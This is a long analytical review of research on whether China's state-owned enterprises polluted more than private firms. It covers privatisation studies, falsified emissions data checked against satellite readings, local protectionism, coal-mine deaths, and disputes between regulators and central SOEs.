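Access to credit may explain part of the cost gap. A scrubber requires a large upfront payment, and Chinese banks have long lent more readily to SOEs. A private firm that cannot borrow may have to cut production instead and lose the profit. Fan and colleagues suggest that freer financial markets could affect private firms' abatement costs. The easy credit that Maurel and Pernet blame for SOEs' weak response may therefore have helped SOEs buy equipment.

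The difference that Fan and colleagues found between state and private firms may also be partly an effect of size, since it matches the difference between large and small firms under daily fines in Chongqing and Shenzhen. Zhang reviews a 2006 survey of 1,000 industrial firms that supports this explanation. Small and medium-sized SOEs spent less on pollution-control technology than private firms did, while large SOEs spent as much.

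According to the *ECIN Replication Package* (2025) that Fan and colleagues released with their study, the data cover manufacturing firms from 2001 to 2009. That would exclude power stations, which are a major source of sulphur dioxide and the main business of several central SOEs. The result is therefore good evidence about state-owned factories but weaker evidence about a power company like Huaneng.

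### What happened when the state sold its firms

Privatisation offers another test, because the same plant keeps operating under a new owner. In *Effects of Ownership Reform on Energy and Emission Intensity of Chinese Firms*, Lu, Jiang and Zhang (2025) applied a difference-in-differences method to data from 1998 to 2007. They estimated that privatisation raised sulphur dioxide intensity by 12.5 per cent and smoke and dust intensity by 12.3 per cent. If state ownership protected polluters, plants should instead have become cleaner after losing that protection.

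A plant that emitted 10 kilograms of sulphur dioxide for every 10,000 yuan of output would emit 11.25 kilograms after privatisation. Its total emissions would depend on its output, rising by 35 per cent if output grew by 20 per cent and staying the same if output fell by about 11 per cent.

Lu and colleagues also found that privatised firms changed their energy mix, invested less in cleaner production methods and focused more on treating pollution at the end of the process. This fits the low fines of the period, which gave an owner who keeps the profit more reason than a state manager to save money on pollution control.

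The estimate applies to the firms the government chose to sell. Zhang describes Chinese privatisation as gradual and selective, with the central government keeping control of industries it considered essential to national security. The 12.5 per cent figure therefore does not predict what would happen if the government sold Sinopec. The figure could also be wrong for the firms the government did sell, if officials tended to sell plants that were already becoming dirtier relative to others.

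Evidence from other countries is also mixed. One study in Zhang's review found that state ownership improved the environmental performance of Czech firms from 1993 to 1998. Another linked privatisation to 55 per cent lower emissions from power plants in former Soviet republics in the late 2000s.

### How the results can all be true

The main studies differ in what they measure and over which years.

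| Study | Data | Years | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maurel and Pernet, working paper | Industries within cities | 2002–2007 | Total emissions | No clear cut where SOEs dominate |
| Fan and colleagues | Firms | 2001–2009 | Emission cuts | SOEs cut more |
| Lu and colleagues | Firms | 1998–2007 | Intensity | Higher after privatisation |
| Zhang | Cities | 2003–2009 | Removal rate | Rises as the SOE share rises |

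City totals include new plants, which a comparison of the same firms over time leaves out. In the invented example below, existing plants in both cities cut their emissions, state plants by 15 per cent and private plants by 10 per cent.

| Emissions in tonnes | State-dominated city, before | State-dominated city, after | Private-dominated city, before | Private-dominated city, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
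| Existing state plants | 80 | 68 | 20 | 17 |
| Existing private plants | 20 | 18 | 80 | 72 |
| New plants | 0 | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

A researcher could find in firm data that state plants cut pollution more than other plants did, yet find in city data that a state-dominated city did not cut it at all. Something like this may have happened in China, because state-owned power companies were expanding. Their share of the industry's revenue rose from 74 per cent in 2004 to 86 per cent in 2009.

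In Zhang's data on 159 cities, those with a larger SOE share in power, steel and cement had lower removal rates on average. These cities started with lower rates but caught up, and when Zhang followed each city over time, its removal rate rose as its SOE share rose.

The effect was small. A 10-percentage-point rise in a city's SOE share was associated with a rise of about half a percentage point in its removal rate. Over the same six years, the removal rate rose by about 26 percentage points for reasons common to all cities, such as national policy and better technology.

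Even that small effect may reflect plant closures rather than greater effort by SOEs. The government was closing small, heavily polluting plants at the time, and Zhang acknowledges that the closures may overlap with the growth of the state sector. If a city closed a private power station that had no scrubber, the city's SOE share and removal rate would both rise even if no state plant changed its behavior.

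Zhang's explanation is that SOEs treated sulphur control as a political task. He supports this with the finding that they responded less than private firms to a subsidy for removing sulphur. Ye and Zhao cite a similar pattern in electricity use from 2006 to 2010, when private firms responded more to prices and SOEs more to official orders and performance evaluations. *Industrial structure, energy-saving regulations and energy intensity* (2017) likewise concludes from city data that SOEs can help carry out low-carbon policy. If these accounts are right, SOEs' behaviour should depend on how much the government cares about pollution at the time. After the tougher Environmental Protection Law of 2015, SOEs increased their environmental investment more than other firms did, and air quality improved more in regions where SOEs made up more of the economy.

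The firm-level results are better evidence of whether SOEs responded to the 2006 targets because they compare firms directly, but the city results better show how much pollution residents still faced.

### Faked readings and satellite checks

This evidence depends on emissions figures that firms largely supply themselves. For the ministry data that Maurel and Pernet used, firms answer a detailed questionnaire and experts check the answers through unannounced visits. Some SOE subsidiaries have nonetheless falsified their data on a large scale. Dialogue Earth's *Chinese companies caught falsifying environmental data* reports that in June 2014 the environment ministry and the national planning agency named 19 companies that had faked their sulphur-removal figures. The list included the country's five major power companies, the oil company PetroChina and the coal producer Shenhua, and all of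 them were repeat offenders.

These firms had a financial reason to cheat, because the government paid power plants a higher electricity price for removing sulphur. Three subsidiaries of the state-owned China Resources Group received more than 100 million yuan a year in such subsidies, while together emitting over 30,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide. Penalties for falsifying data were also lower than penalties for breaking the emission standard, so a plant that could not meet the standard had a reason to lie about its emissions.

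The list does not show that SOEs cheated more often than private firms, because state companies ran most of the power industry. The 2016 shutdown orders have the same base-rate problem.

Cheating of this kind makes buying equipment an unreliable sign of lower emissions. At a coal-chemicals company owned by Datang, one of the five power companies, the scrubbers were off for 174 days in 2013. If the plant ran steadily all year, a scrubber that captures 90 per cent of the gas when running would capture only about 47 per cent over the year. SOEs' heavy investment in pollution control could therefore overstate how much they cleaned up.

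Satellite data can be used to check smokestack readings because plant managers cannot manipulate it. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared satellite data with hourly readings from smokestack monitors at coal power plants. In July 2014 the limit for existing plants fell from 400 milligrams of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre to 200 in most areas, and to 50 in heavily polluted, populous regions. Across 256 plants in four provinces, the smokestack readings fell by about 14 per cent.

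A satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide in an area, so Karplus and colleagues restricted the comparison to 35 plants that each accounted for at least half of the power capacity within 35 kilometres. The table gives their estimates for these plants, converted from a logarithmic scale.

| New limit | Change in smokestack readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|
| 200 mg per cubic metre | −28% | −19% |
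| 50 mg per cubic metre | −40% | None |

Under the looser limit, the smokestack readings and the satellite data both show a substantial fall. The two match almost exactly when the sample includes only plants that make up at least 70 per cent of nearby capacity. Under the stricter limit, the smokestack readings show a larger fall, but the satellite data show none.

Karplus and colleagues consider falsified data a plausible explanation for the gap. Some plants in the strict regions stopped reporting data for a few weeks, blaming faulty control equipment, and then reported much better compliance when they resumed. But managers may have moved production to dirtier units that had no monitors. Emissions from nearby factories do not seem to explain the gap, since their readings did not change significantly.

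The strict regions supplied only 190 monthly observations, probably from about seven plants, so the estimate could depend heavily on a few plants. Not every plant falsified its data, since plants in the strict regions reported meeting the new limit only about half the time after the deadline, and a manager who was making up numbers would presumably have reported compliance.

Misreporting distorts the percentage change in a firm's emissions only if the share it reports changes. A firm that reported 80 per cent of its emissions before a target and 72 per cent afterwards would appear to have cut them by 10 per cent even if they had stayed the same. If SOEs were under more political pressure than private firms to show results, Fan and colleagues' data may exaggerate their cuts. The privatisation estimate could also be wrong, because intensity would appear to rise after a sale if new owners reported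 more honestly than state managers had.

Official pollution data are least reliable for the early years of the 2006 policy. Stoerk (2017) found that they differed from satellite data until 2008, when the government became able to monitor sulphur dioxide effectively. Before then, provincial governments responded to the policy largely by talking more about pollution. They later made real cuts by closing small, inefficient power units, and the policy eventually reduced pollution by 11 per cent. Maurel and Pernet's working paper uses official data that end in 2007, so it covers only the period when those data were weakest. Fan and colleagues' data run to 2009 and include at least some of the better years.

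The national clean-up was real. *India Is Overtaking China as the World's Largest Emitter of Anthropogenic Sulfur Dioxide* uses satellite data to estimate that China emitted 12 to 16 grams of sulphur dioxide per kilogram of coal in 2005–2007 and only 2 to 3 grams by 2015. SOEs ran most of the coal power industry, so this fall of about 80 per cent would have been hard to achieve without large cuts at state plants. It is hard to tell from satellite data whether private plants did better than state plants, because most plants stand too close to others. Only 16 per cent of the power plants in Karplus and colleagues' data were isolated enough for the comparison.

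## How local officials shielded polluters

The central government set the 2006 sulphur dioxide targets, but city and county officials decided how hard to press each plant. Some officials shielded firms from national rules to protect growth, jobs or revenue, or for private gain, a practice known as local protectionism. It benefited large private firms as well as SOEs.

### Why a mayor protects a factory

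A mayor's promotion depends on higher-level officials. Until 2004, these officials judged provincial leaders on economic growth, according to *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015). Lower-level leaders who wanted promotion had good reason to keep factories open and growing.

Losing a single plant can cost far more in tax than a fine brings in. Li and Zhan describe a private pump manufacturer in Guangzhou that employs more than 600 people and pays 20 million yuan a year in tax. In 2018 the district's environmental protection bureau fined the company and most of its neighbours up to 100,000 yuan each. If such a fine made the company just 1 percentage point more likely to leave, the expected loss of tax would be 200,000 yuan a year, twice the largest fine.

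Before the vertical reform, local governments controlled the environmental bureaus, so a mayor could restrain a bureau without breaking the law. A director who pursued an important plant put the bureau's budget and their own career at risk. The mayor could ask for a delay or a smaller fine, and a director who expected such a request might never open the case.

The same control lets a mayor act quickly. In February 2015 the environment ministry summoned the mayor of Linyi, in Shandong, after inspectors found major violations at 13 of the city's 15 largest companies. Five days later, as van der Kamp recounts in *Clean Air at What Cost?*, city leaders ordered 57 of Linyi's largest factories to stop production, and the authorities cut off electricity to an entire industrial park at midnight. The city had the power to stop its biggest polluters all along, but used it on this scale only after the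 ministry intervened.

Van Rooij, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Centralizing Trends and Pollution Law Enforcement in China*, found that enforcement became stricter and more frequent as the central government took more control, but that this did little to reduce pollution. Enforcement was much stronger in richer and more urban areas than inland. They conclude that local interests kept enforcement too weak to have much effect. The regional gap fits that conclusion, because a poor county loses more when a plant closes, but the gap may also exist because poor counties have fewer inspectors. Kostka and Nahm add that central bodies sometimes shirk enforcement too, so centralizing power does not always help.

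### Protection for large private firms

Li and Zhan's fieldwork shows how private firms obtain protection. In 2018 and 2019 they studied 24 firms in Guangzhou, Wenzhou and Nantong, and interviewed 57 people, including owners, managers, business association leaders and local officials.

The owner of the Guangzhou pump company, referred to as Mr S, was a member of the local people's congress. The bureau had found too much ammonia in wastewater from his industrial zone and penalised 80 per cent of the firms there. Mr S objected that the district had promised to connect the zone to a treatment plant but had not finished the pipes. The bureau rejected his argument. When he appealed to the district government, officials admitted their fault but said they could not change the bureau's decision.

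Mr S then telephoned the district head, whom he knew from meetings and company visits. The district head weighed the company's contribution to the local economy and agreed to mediate. The bureau waived the penalty, and in return Mr S's company and others agreed to truck their wastewater to treatment plants until the pipes were ready.

Mr S had a reasonable defence, so the waiver may have been fair. But the formal appeal failed and the telephone call worked, and the owner of a small workshop probably could not have made that call.

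Small firms in Wenzhou did not get this protection. In 2013 the city ordered the synthetic leather industry to remove at least half of its production lines by the end of 2015. The industry's association tried to organise a petition, but its larger members refused to sign because they were happy to see cheaper competitors close. By the deadline, 77 per cent of the synthetic leather firms in one district had shut, almost all of them small. A Wenzhou environmental official told Li and Zhan that small firms' profits made little difference, so "it is not a pity to eliminate them".

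The larger Wenzhou firms survived by upgrading their equipment or closing one or two production lines. Their survival is weaker evidence of protection than the Guangzhou case, because the larger firms could afford to comply, unlike the small ones.

Large and small firms in Nantong both wanted a closer sewage plant. The city required 38 steel-cable factories in one district to use a plant that did not serve their area, so they had to truck their wastewater there. About ten larger companies lobbied for a new plant nearby and agreed to pay most of the cost. The district approved it and set up an SOE to be the largest shareholder. The lobbying helped these firms comply more cheaply rather than escape the rules.

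Li and Zhan conclude that officials protect firms that are valuable to the local economy and to their own careers. This supports the view that size explains part of the apparent favouritism towards SOEs. But the interviews do not rule out that a large SOE gets more help than a private firm of the same size, because Li and Zhan did not study lobbying by SOEs and chose cities with strong private industry.

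### Cities that kept pollution data private

City officials can also protect a polluter by keeping the company's environmental record from the public. For a long time this took no effort. *Explaining Environmental Information* (2020) describes a period when Chinese law required environmental agencies to release very little data. Residents had no right to request more, and nobody had to tell them when a factory broke the rules.

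National regulations later required local governments to publish more environmental information. In *Undermining Authoritarian Innovation*, Lorentzen, Landry and Yasuda (2014) found that cities dominated by large industrial firms were slower to do so. The effect appeared strongest where the largest firm was in a highly polluting industry. The most polluted cities were not the slowest, even when the researchers measured pollution by satellite to avoid relying on official figures, which suggests that officials were not mainly hiding bad news.

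An earlier version of the study, *Transparent Authoritarianism?*, compared cities using an index of environmental transparency. It found that cities that relied relatively heavily on one industrial firm tended to resist disclosure. Cities with weak finances also disclosed less, which the researchers attribute to the cost of collecting and publishing data. A city that disclosed little might therefore have been protecting a company or short of money.

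The link between disclosure and a dominant polluter is good evidence that large firms had influence. But the result concerns how much a city depended on its largest firms, not who owned them. The researchers see this dependence as a legacy of the planned economy, so many of these firms may have been SOEs. Even so, the firms' importance to the city could explain the secrecy just as well as state ownership could.

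### Enforcement near water monitors

If officials enforce the law when their careers depend on it, firms whose pollution the central government measures should face stricter enforcement than their neighbours. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) tested this using river monitoring stations. A station detects pollution only from upstream, so a factory 2 kilometres upstream can worsen a mayor's results but one the same distance downstream cannot.

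The central government began pressing local leaders on water quality in 2003. It set targets for each monitoring station, and provincial leaders later passed targets down to cities and counties and considered them when deciding promotions. Guojun He and colleagues compared polluting firms just upstream and just downstream of 161 stations from 2000 to 2007. This regression discontinuity design compares cases on either side of a line where a policy changes abruptly, and assumes that nothing else relevant changes there.

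That assumption is plausible here because officials had mostly chosen the sites in the 1990s, before the readings affected careers, for reasons such as the river's depth and speed. Firms on the two sides also had similar productivity, profits and employment before 2003.

In a dataset of emissions, upstream firms emitted 52 to 57 per cent less organic water pollution, measured as chemical oxygen demand (COD), than comparable downstream firms. In a separate dataset of business accounts, upstream firms had at least 24 per cent lower total factor productivity, which measures how much a firm produces from a given amount of labour, equipment and materials. Upstream firms had bought treatment equipment that cleaned the water but did not add to output, and they ran their plants for about 200 fewer hours a year.

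Several further results point to officials' incentives:

- The productivity gap was close to zero from 2000 to 2002 and appeared in 2003. Firms in non-polluting industries had no such gap.
- The gap was large in cities whose Party secretary was under 56. It was small and not statistically significant under older secretaries, who had little chance of promotion because of an unwritten age limit of 57.
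- The gap was larger near automatic stations, which send readings straight to the central government, than near manual ones, where local officials can tamper with the results more easily.
- Upstream firms paid more in discharge fees in 2004, although upstream firms emitted less.

The last result suggests that bureaus charged the two groups at different rates. It is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of each firm's fees with its emissions, because the two figures come from separate datasets and the researchers could match only about a tenth of the firms across them.

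Firms reported their own emissions, and government auditors made random checks. He and colleagues argue that firms had little reason to lie because the law barred officials from using these figures to punish them. The separate accounts also show that upstream firms needed more equipment and were less productive. False reporting would not have caused either, so it is unlikely that these firms merely reported less pollution.

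Cleaning up was expensive, which helps explain why officials did not press every firm equally. Guojun He and colleagues estimate that a 10 per cent cut in COD reduced a firm's productivity by 2 to 4 per cent. A mayor who forced that cut on a factory downstream of the monitoring station would lose output without improving the station's readings.

Local governments were sometimes explicit that their target was the readings at monitoring stations. *Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2018) cites an internal order from December 2017 in which a city government told a list of polluting firms to shut temporarily until the readings at three stations met the national standard.

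Chen, Kahn and colleagues point out that national targets focused on chemical oxygen demand (COD), so local officials had little incentive to cut lead, mercury or phenol, which are more harmful. They also found that uneven regulation along rivers pushed polluting industry upstream, where its waste harmed more people downstream.

These findings suggest that officials do not always protect large firms. The productivity loss near monitors was statistically significant only among firms with at least 50 employees. Large plants have the biggest effect on a monitor's readings, so a mayor who needs better readings has the most to gain from regulating them. Officials may therefore regulate large firms most closely near monitors, even though they protect those firms most where pollution is not measured.

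Ownership may also have mattered. Private firms accounted for most of the productivity loss, and the effect on SOEs was not significant. Guojun He and colleagues suggest that SOEs had more bargaining power and faced weaker enforcement, but they urge caution because their sample contained few SOEs. The ownership comparison covers productivity, not emissions, so SOEs might instead have cleaned up at a lower cost. Fan and colleagues estimated much lower abatement costs for SOEs, which makes this plausible, although they studied sulphur dioxide rather than water pollution.

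### Deaths in state-owned coal mines

Coal-mine safety is a second test of local protectionism, and in one way a better one than pollution, because deaths are harder to hide than discharges. It also shows what happened when mines remained state-owned but came under a different level of government.

China's 94 "key" state mines produced nearly half of its coal in 2003. The central Ministry of Coal Industry oversaw these mines until 1998. Many were losing money, so in March 1998 the central government handed their management and safety supervision to the provinces, which also began to receive the mines' taxes. This gave the provinces a financial stake in the mines they were meant to supervise. In February 2001 the central government took back safety supervision.

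Jia and Nie (2017), in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, found that death rates were higher under provincial control. Their 2011 draft covers 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005. On average, about 2.5 miners died per million tonnes of coal, and provincial control raised the rate by about half that average. In a province that produced 20 million tonnes a year, this would mean about 25 more deaths annually.

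The change happened everywhere at once, so this comparison cannot rule out some other national cause. Jia and Nie therefore looked at the vice-governor responsible for safety in each province. They reasoned that a vice-governor born in the province could more easily collude with mine managers, because illegal deals depend on trust and local connections. During the years of provincial control, when the average was 3.3 deaths per million tonnes, provinces with a locally born vice-governor had about 4 more deaths per million tonnes than other provinces. Before 1998 and after 2001, the vice-governor's birthplace made no significant difference.

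That timing is the best evidence for collusion. If locally born vice-governors were simply less competent, deaths should have been higher under them in the other years too. The estimates held up when Jia and Nie removed an extreme 1998 figure for one province. But birthplace is only an indirect measure of collusion, and Jia and Nie did not observe any deals between the vice-governors and the mines.

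After a flood killed 81 miners in Nandan County, Guangxi, in July 2001, local officials helped the mine's owner cover up the disaster. Investigators later found that the head of the county had taken 3.21 million yuan in bribes over the previous two years.

The state owned the key mines throughout, but their safety record worsened when the provinces that collected their taxes also supervised them. This suggests that a regulator's closeness to a firm can matter even when ownership does not change.

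Competition for promotion may affect mine safety as well. Shi and Xi (2016), in *Neighborhood Effects in Bureaucracy*, found that mining deaths in a city tended to rise and fall with deaths in other cities in the same province, but not with deaths in nearby cities across the provincial border. Leaders in the same province compete for promotion, so they may try only to avoid doing worse than their rivals. But cities in the same province also share policies and inspectors, which could produce the same pattern.

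### Former officials in senior management

Personal connections can protect state-owned and private firms alike. Fisman and Wang studied publicly listed companies in mining, oil, chemicals, metals and construction from 2008 to 2013. Their data cover 1,332 worker deaths. They call a company connected if one of its top executives had been a mayor or vice-mayor in the company's home city, or a provincial or central official of at least that rank.

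The table shows the averages before any adjustment. The lower three rows cover only companies that gained or lost a connection during the period, which makes the two groups more alike.

| | Connected | Not connected |
|---|---|---|
| Worker deaths per 1,000 employees a year | 0.084 | 0.024 |
| Press reports of a major safety violation, in years without deaths | 0% | 4.6% |
| Press reports of a major safety violation, in years with deaths | 16% | 15.8% |
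| Companies fined for pollution in a given year | 7.1% | 17.0% |

Fisman and Wang found that politically connected companies had two to three times the worker death rate of other companies, after adjusting for size, industry, province and the state's ownership share. The gap remained when they compared the same company with and without a connected executive. State ownership therefore does not explain the gap, even though connected companies had more of it on average.

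Connections seem to have helped companies avoid scrutiny before an accident, but not after one. In years without deaths, Fisman and Wang found no reports of major violations at connected companies, although the numbers are small enough that this could be chance. In years with deaths, connected and unconnected companies had almost the same rate of reported major violations. Over the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, the share prices of connected companies fell by about 8 per cent relative to those of unconnected companies, perhaps because investors expected the connected companies to lose their protection.

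Fisman and Wang explain this with a model of a safety regulator who weighs the trouble of an inspection against the career damage of a fatal accident. A firm that neglects safety has a chance *p* of a fatal accident in each of two periods, and an accident in the first forces it to comply in the second. The chance of an accident is therefore *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*, or *p*(2 − *p*). The regulator never inspects if

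cost of inspecting > *p*(2 − *p*) × career cost of an accident.

Suppose *p* is 10 per cent and an accident would damage the regulator's career by the equivalent of 1 million yuan. The expected damage is 190,000 yuan. If inspecting an ordinary firm costs 50,000 yuan, the regulator has a reason to inspect it. If a former vice-mayor runs the firm and can make trouble for the regulator, the cost might be 300,000 yuan, and the regulator will not inspect it. Tripling the career damage would raise the expected damage to 570,000 yuan and make even the connected firm worth inspecting.

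Some provinces made such a change by adopting "no safety, no promotion" rules, which barred officials from promotion if their area missed its safety targets. In provinces that adopted the rules during the study period, the death rate fell by 86 per cent at connected companies and by 30 per cent at others. Deaths were also falling nationally, but the fall was much larger at connected companies, as the model predicts.

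Part of that fall may be due to false reporting. From 2004 the central government gave each province a ceiling on accidental deaths, and exceeding it could block officials' promotions. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) found a sharp break in reported deaths at the ceiling, which suggests that officials manipulated the figures. The earlier gap between connected and other companies is harder to attribute to false reporting, because it was just as large for accidents that killed at least three people, which are difficult to hide.

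The safety rules may also have weakened pollution enforcement. After provinces adopted them, connected companies were about 15 percentage points less likely than others to receive a pollution fine in a given year. Fisman and Wang suggest that these companies began using their influence to avoid pollution rules once it no longer helped them avoid safety rules. The evidence for this shift is tentative. The estimate is no longer statistically significant when they compare each company only with itself over time, and they had no emissions data to check whether connected companies had become cleaner.

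## Interviews and case files on central state-owned firms

Mayors could usually close the local factories they had protected, as Linyi's leaders did within five days. They have much less power over a central SOE, which answers to Beijing. Eaton and Kostka studied what happens when these firms pollute. They collected records of violations, interviewed officials and managers, and traced several disputes in which local governments tried to make a central SOE pay.

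### The violation database

Eaton and Kostka's database lists 2,370 violations by central SOEs and their subsidiaries from 2004 to 2016. Some are procedural, such as starting a project without an approved environmental assessment, and others are industrial accidents that killed people. They took 2,255 of the cases from the website of the Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs, a Chinese non-governmental organisation that gathers monthly reports from local bureaus. The rest came from the environment ministry, a crowd-sourced pollution map and the press.

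Air pollution accounts for 60 per cent of the violations and water pollution for 26 per cent. The power industry committed 45 per cent of all violations, typically when coal plants exceeded the limits for sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides or soot. Six firms account for 62 per cent of the total. The preprint of Eaton and Kostka's study gives the number of violations for each firm.

| Central SOE | Industry | Recorded violations |
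|---|---|---|
| Guodian | Power | 301 |
| Huadian | Power | 274 |
| Huaneng | Power | 262 |
| Datang | Power | 232 |
| Sinopec | Oil and gas | 211 |
| CNPC, including PetroChina | Oil and gas | 181 |

Eaton and Kostka state that their data cannot be used to compare central SOEs with local SOEs, private firms or foreign-owned firms. The database shows that central SOEs broke the law many times, but not whether they did so at a higher rate than other firms.

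The raw numbers are hard to judge because these companies are so large. Guodian's 301 violations come to about 23 a year. *Red and Green?* (Leutert and Zhu, 2026), a study of the people who run central SOEs in the power industry, reports that the average central SOE had 191 subsidiaries in 2010. If Guodian had that many, bureaus recorded about one violation a year for every eight subsidiaries.

The database is also incomplete. It contains about 180 violations a year, while bureaus imposed about 167,000 penalties a year on all firms from 2016 to 2020. Central SOEs run a small share of China's plants but some of the largest, so their true number of violations is probably much higher. Eaton and Kostka assume that these firms used their influence to keep some violations out of the press and official records. If so, the firms with the most influence may have the fewest recorded violations.

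Differences between provinces are hard to interpret for the same reason. Shandong had 255 recorded violations, 176 of them in the power industry, and Hainan had seven. Provinces where industrial SOEs earned more revenue had more violations, with a correlation of 0.69 (1 would be a perfect match). Violations correlated almost as strongly with spending on treating industrial pollution (0.65), but much less with wastewater pollution (0.34). Provinces that spend heavily on treatment may have more dirty industry, or they may take pollution more seriously and record more of it.

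### Why regulators had little power

Eaton and Kostka conducted more than 190 interviews with government officials, business managers and people from civil society in Beijing and five provincial-level regions between 2010 and 2012. The research was about environmental policy in general, but the difficulty of regulating central SOEs came up in one place after another, so it is less likely that the researchers found the problem only because they were looking for it. But local officials had targets to meet, which gave them a reason to blame firms they did not control.

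One of these officials worked for the economic commission of an industrial district in Shanxi. Central and provincial SOEs used 60 per cent of the energy consumed by the district's larger firms, and the two biggest users were power companies that belonged to a subsidiary of State Grid, the central SOE that runs most of the country's electricity network. The district wanted them to save energy and appealed to the city, then the province, and finally State Grid's headquarters in Beijing, without success. Officials also worried that if they pushed too hard, the companies might cut off the district's power.

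The case concerns energy use rather than pollution, but a pollution inspector would have faced the same obstacles. Managers of central SOEs often also hold posts in the local government or Party, and bureaus in industrial areas have small, poorly equipped inspection teams. Formal orders do not always help. The steelmaker Angang refused to replace substandard coke ovens and dust-removal equipment, then ignored an order from the Liaoning provincial bureau to stop production. The only result of the order was that Angang was put on a national blacklist.

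Administrative rank explains part of this weakness, but probably less than Eaton and Kostka suggest. They count 54 heads of central SOEs with full ministerial rank, citing Brødsgaard's *Politics and Business Group Formation in China* (2012). Leutert and Zhu put the heads of the largest central SOEs one step lower, at vice-ministerial rank, except for a few who had previously held higher posts. The heads of the other central SOEs rank lower still.

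If Leutert and Zhu are right, the environment ministry has outranked most SOE heads since it became a full ministry in 2008. City and county bureaus still rank far below SOE heads. Rank is therefore a good explanation for the trouble in Shanxi but a weaker one for trouble in Beijing. Later research on central inspections also linked rank to pollution, which returned faster at higher-ranking SOEs.

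Officials in Beijing had trouble controlling the big oil companies. In *Under the Dome*, a 2015 documentary by the journalist Chai Jing, an environment ministry official said the ministry kept quiet about fuel standards because speaking up would show people it had no teeth. An official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the national planning agency, said of the oil companies that "they don't pay us any mind". The companies' economic importance and ties to senior leaders probably explain this better than rank does, since the NDRC is one of the most powerful bodies in the central government.

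### What SASAC rewarded

Eaton and Kostka's second explanation is central protectionism, in which central bodies shield central SOEs by rewarding size and profit above compliance. SASAC evaluated managers mainly on profit and return on equity, so spending on pollution control would make a manager look worse. It also pressed firms to become bigger and stronger so that they could compete with the world's largest companies. Eaton and Kostka do not claim that SASAC officials ordered anyone to ignore the law.

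In September 2011, a human resources manager at one of the state oil companies told the researchers that environmental performance still mattered relatively little for promotion. The manager described an official from Tianjin whom the company had promoted for controlling costs. Energy use had fallen under this official, but the company treated the savings as a by-product of lower costs. After 200 tons of a pollutant leaked at a site in Shaanxi, the company put the official in charge on probation for 18 months.

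This is one person's account of one company, and it fits the rules of the time. SASAC's Order No. 14 (2006), which governs a separate appraisal of the firms themselves, lists profitability, asset quality, debt risk, growth and management as criteria, but not the environment.

Central and local protectionism can reinforce each other. A local government that depends on a central SOE for electricity and jobs has reason to overlook the firm's violations, even if nobody in Beijing asks it to. Eaton and Kostka's data cannot separate the two kinds of protectionism, because an unrecorded violation looks the same whichever level of government ignored it.

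### Three attempts to make central SOEs pay

The disputes that Eaton and Kostka describe show what it took to overcome these obstacles. In May 2013 an accident at Sinopec's subsidiary in Anqing, Anhui province, polluted the air, and residents complained and posted photographs online. The next month the city's environmental protection bureau fined the subsidiary 90,000 yuan. A newspaper headline called it the company's first environmental fine in 40 years.

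The general manager of the Sinopec subsidiary sat on the municipality's standing committee, which would normally have protected the company from the bureau. But the bureau had a new director, a former vice-mayor who often visited the provincial bureau and the ministry to win their support. The city also announced that a serving vice-mayor would handle the matter, and he or she contacted the ministry. Sinopec paid, but Eaton and Kostka think the company would have escaped punishment under an ordinary director.

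The fine was more than twice the national average for 2015, but it was trivial for one of the world's largest companies and well below the cost of the damage to health and the environment. The Anqing case showed that a city bureau could punish a central SOE, but the punishment gave Sinopec almost no financial reason to prevent another accident.

In Lanzhou, the capital of Gansu province, the bureau used publicity instead. PetroChina was the city's largest employer and taxpayer. An explosion at one of its plants killed 11 workers in 2006. In 2014, a benzene leak contaminated the city's water supply and several fires broke out at its refinery. Four serious pollution incidents led to no fines and no civil or criminal charges. PetroChina said such incidents were normal for a company of its size.

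After a fifth incident in January 2015, the bureau held a press conference at which it criticised PetroChina and called on it to apologise to residents. The mayor later said nobody had told him about the press conference beforehand. This was a bold step for a bureau that belonged to the city government, but staying quiet was also risky for its director, because both previous directors had lost their jobs over pollution. The city had another motive, because it had wanted PetroChina to move the refinery out of town since 2011, but neither side was willing to pay the cost of about 60 billion yuan. Eaton and Kostka report no fine for the fifth incident.

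A PetroChina subsidiary leaked oil into soil and water for years at the Changqing oil field in Shaanxi. The authorities charged it more than 110 million yuan in pollution fees and ordered it to pay 850 million yuan in compensation, together more than 10,000 times the fine in Anqing. The company refused to pay, and a vice-governor of the province tried but failed to settle the dispute between PetroChina and the city of Yulin.

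In October 2013 officials persuaded a district court to freeze the oil field's 22 bank accounts. The freeze brought PetroChina back to the negotiations, and the court later released the accounts. Eaton and Kostka do not report how much the company eventually paid.

A district court succeeded where a vice-governor had failed. A vice-governor has roughly the same rank as the head of a large central SOE and cannot simply give the company orders, but a bank has to obey a court's freezing order whatever the rank of its customer. The company needed its accounts every day, so it could not ignore the court for months as it had ignored the bill.

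Other agencies had some success when they controlled something a firm needed. In 2014 a local planning agency in Inner Mongolia found that a Huaneng company was not running its scrubbers properly. The agency cut the company's subsidy for removing sulphur and fined it 17 million yuan, almost 190 times the Anqing fine. In August 2013 the environment ministry stopped approving new projects by PetroChina and Sinopec after the two companies missed pollution targets.

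These cases made the news because they were rare, as Eaton and Kostka point out, so they are a poor guide to how bureaus usually treat central SOEs. They are better evidence of how such a firm resists, for example by refusing to pay a bill the authorities have already issued.

### The argument that ownership gives control

State ownership could also make firms easier to regulate, because the Party has a power of appointment over their leaders that it does not have over private owners. *Eldest Sons of the Republic*, a 2025 article in The China Quarterly, describes the leaders of central SOEs as both managers and Party officials, whom the Party controls through this power.

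Leutert and Zhu traced the careers of 92 leaders of 21 central SOEs in the power industry from 2003 to 2022. The Party moved leaders from one SOE to another five times in the decade before Xi Jinping took power in late 2012, and 26 times in the decade after.

But promotion is a weaker incentive than this suggests. The table shows where leaders went after leaving their posts, with percentages calculated from Leutert and Zhu's figures.

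| Next step | Leaders | Share of departures |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement or removal | 41 | 48% |
| Another SOE | 31 | 36% |
| Central government | 9 | 10% |
| Local government | 4 | 5% |
| Other | 1 | 1% |

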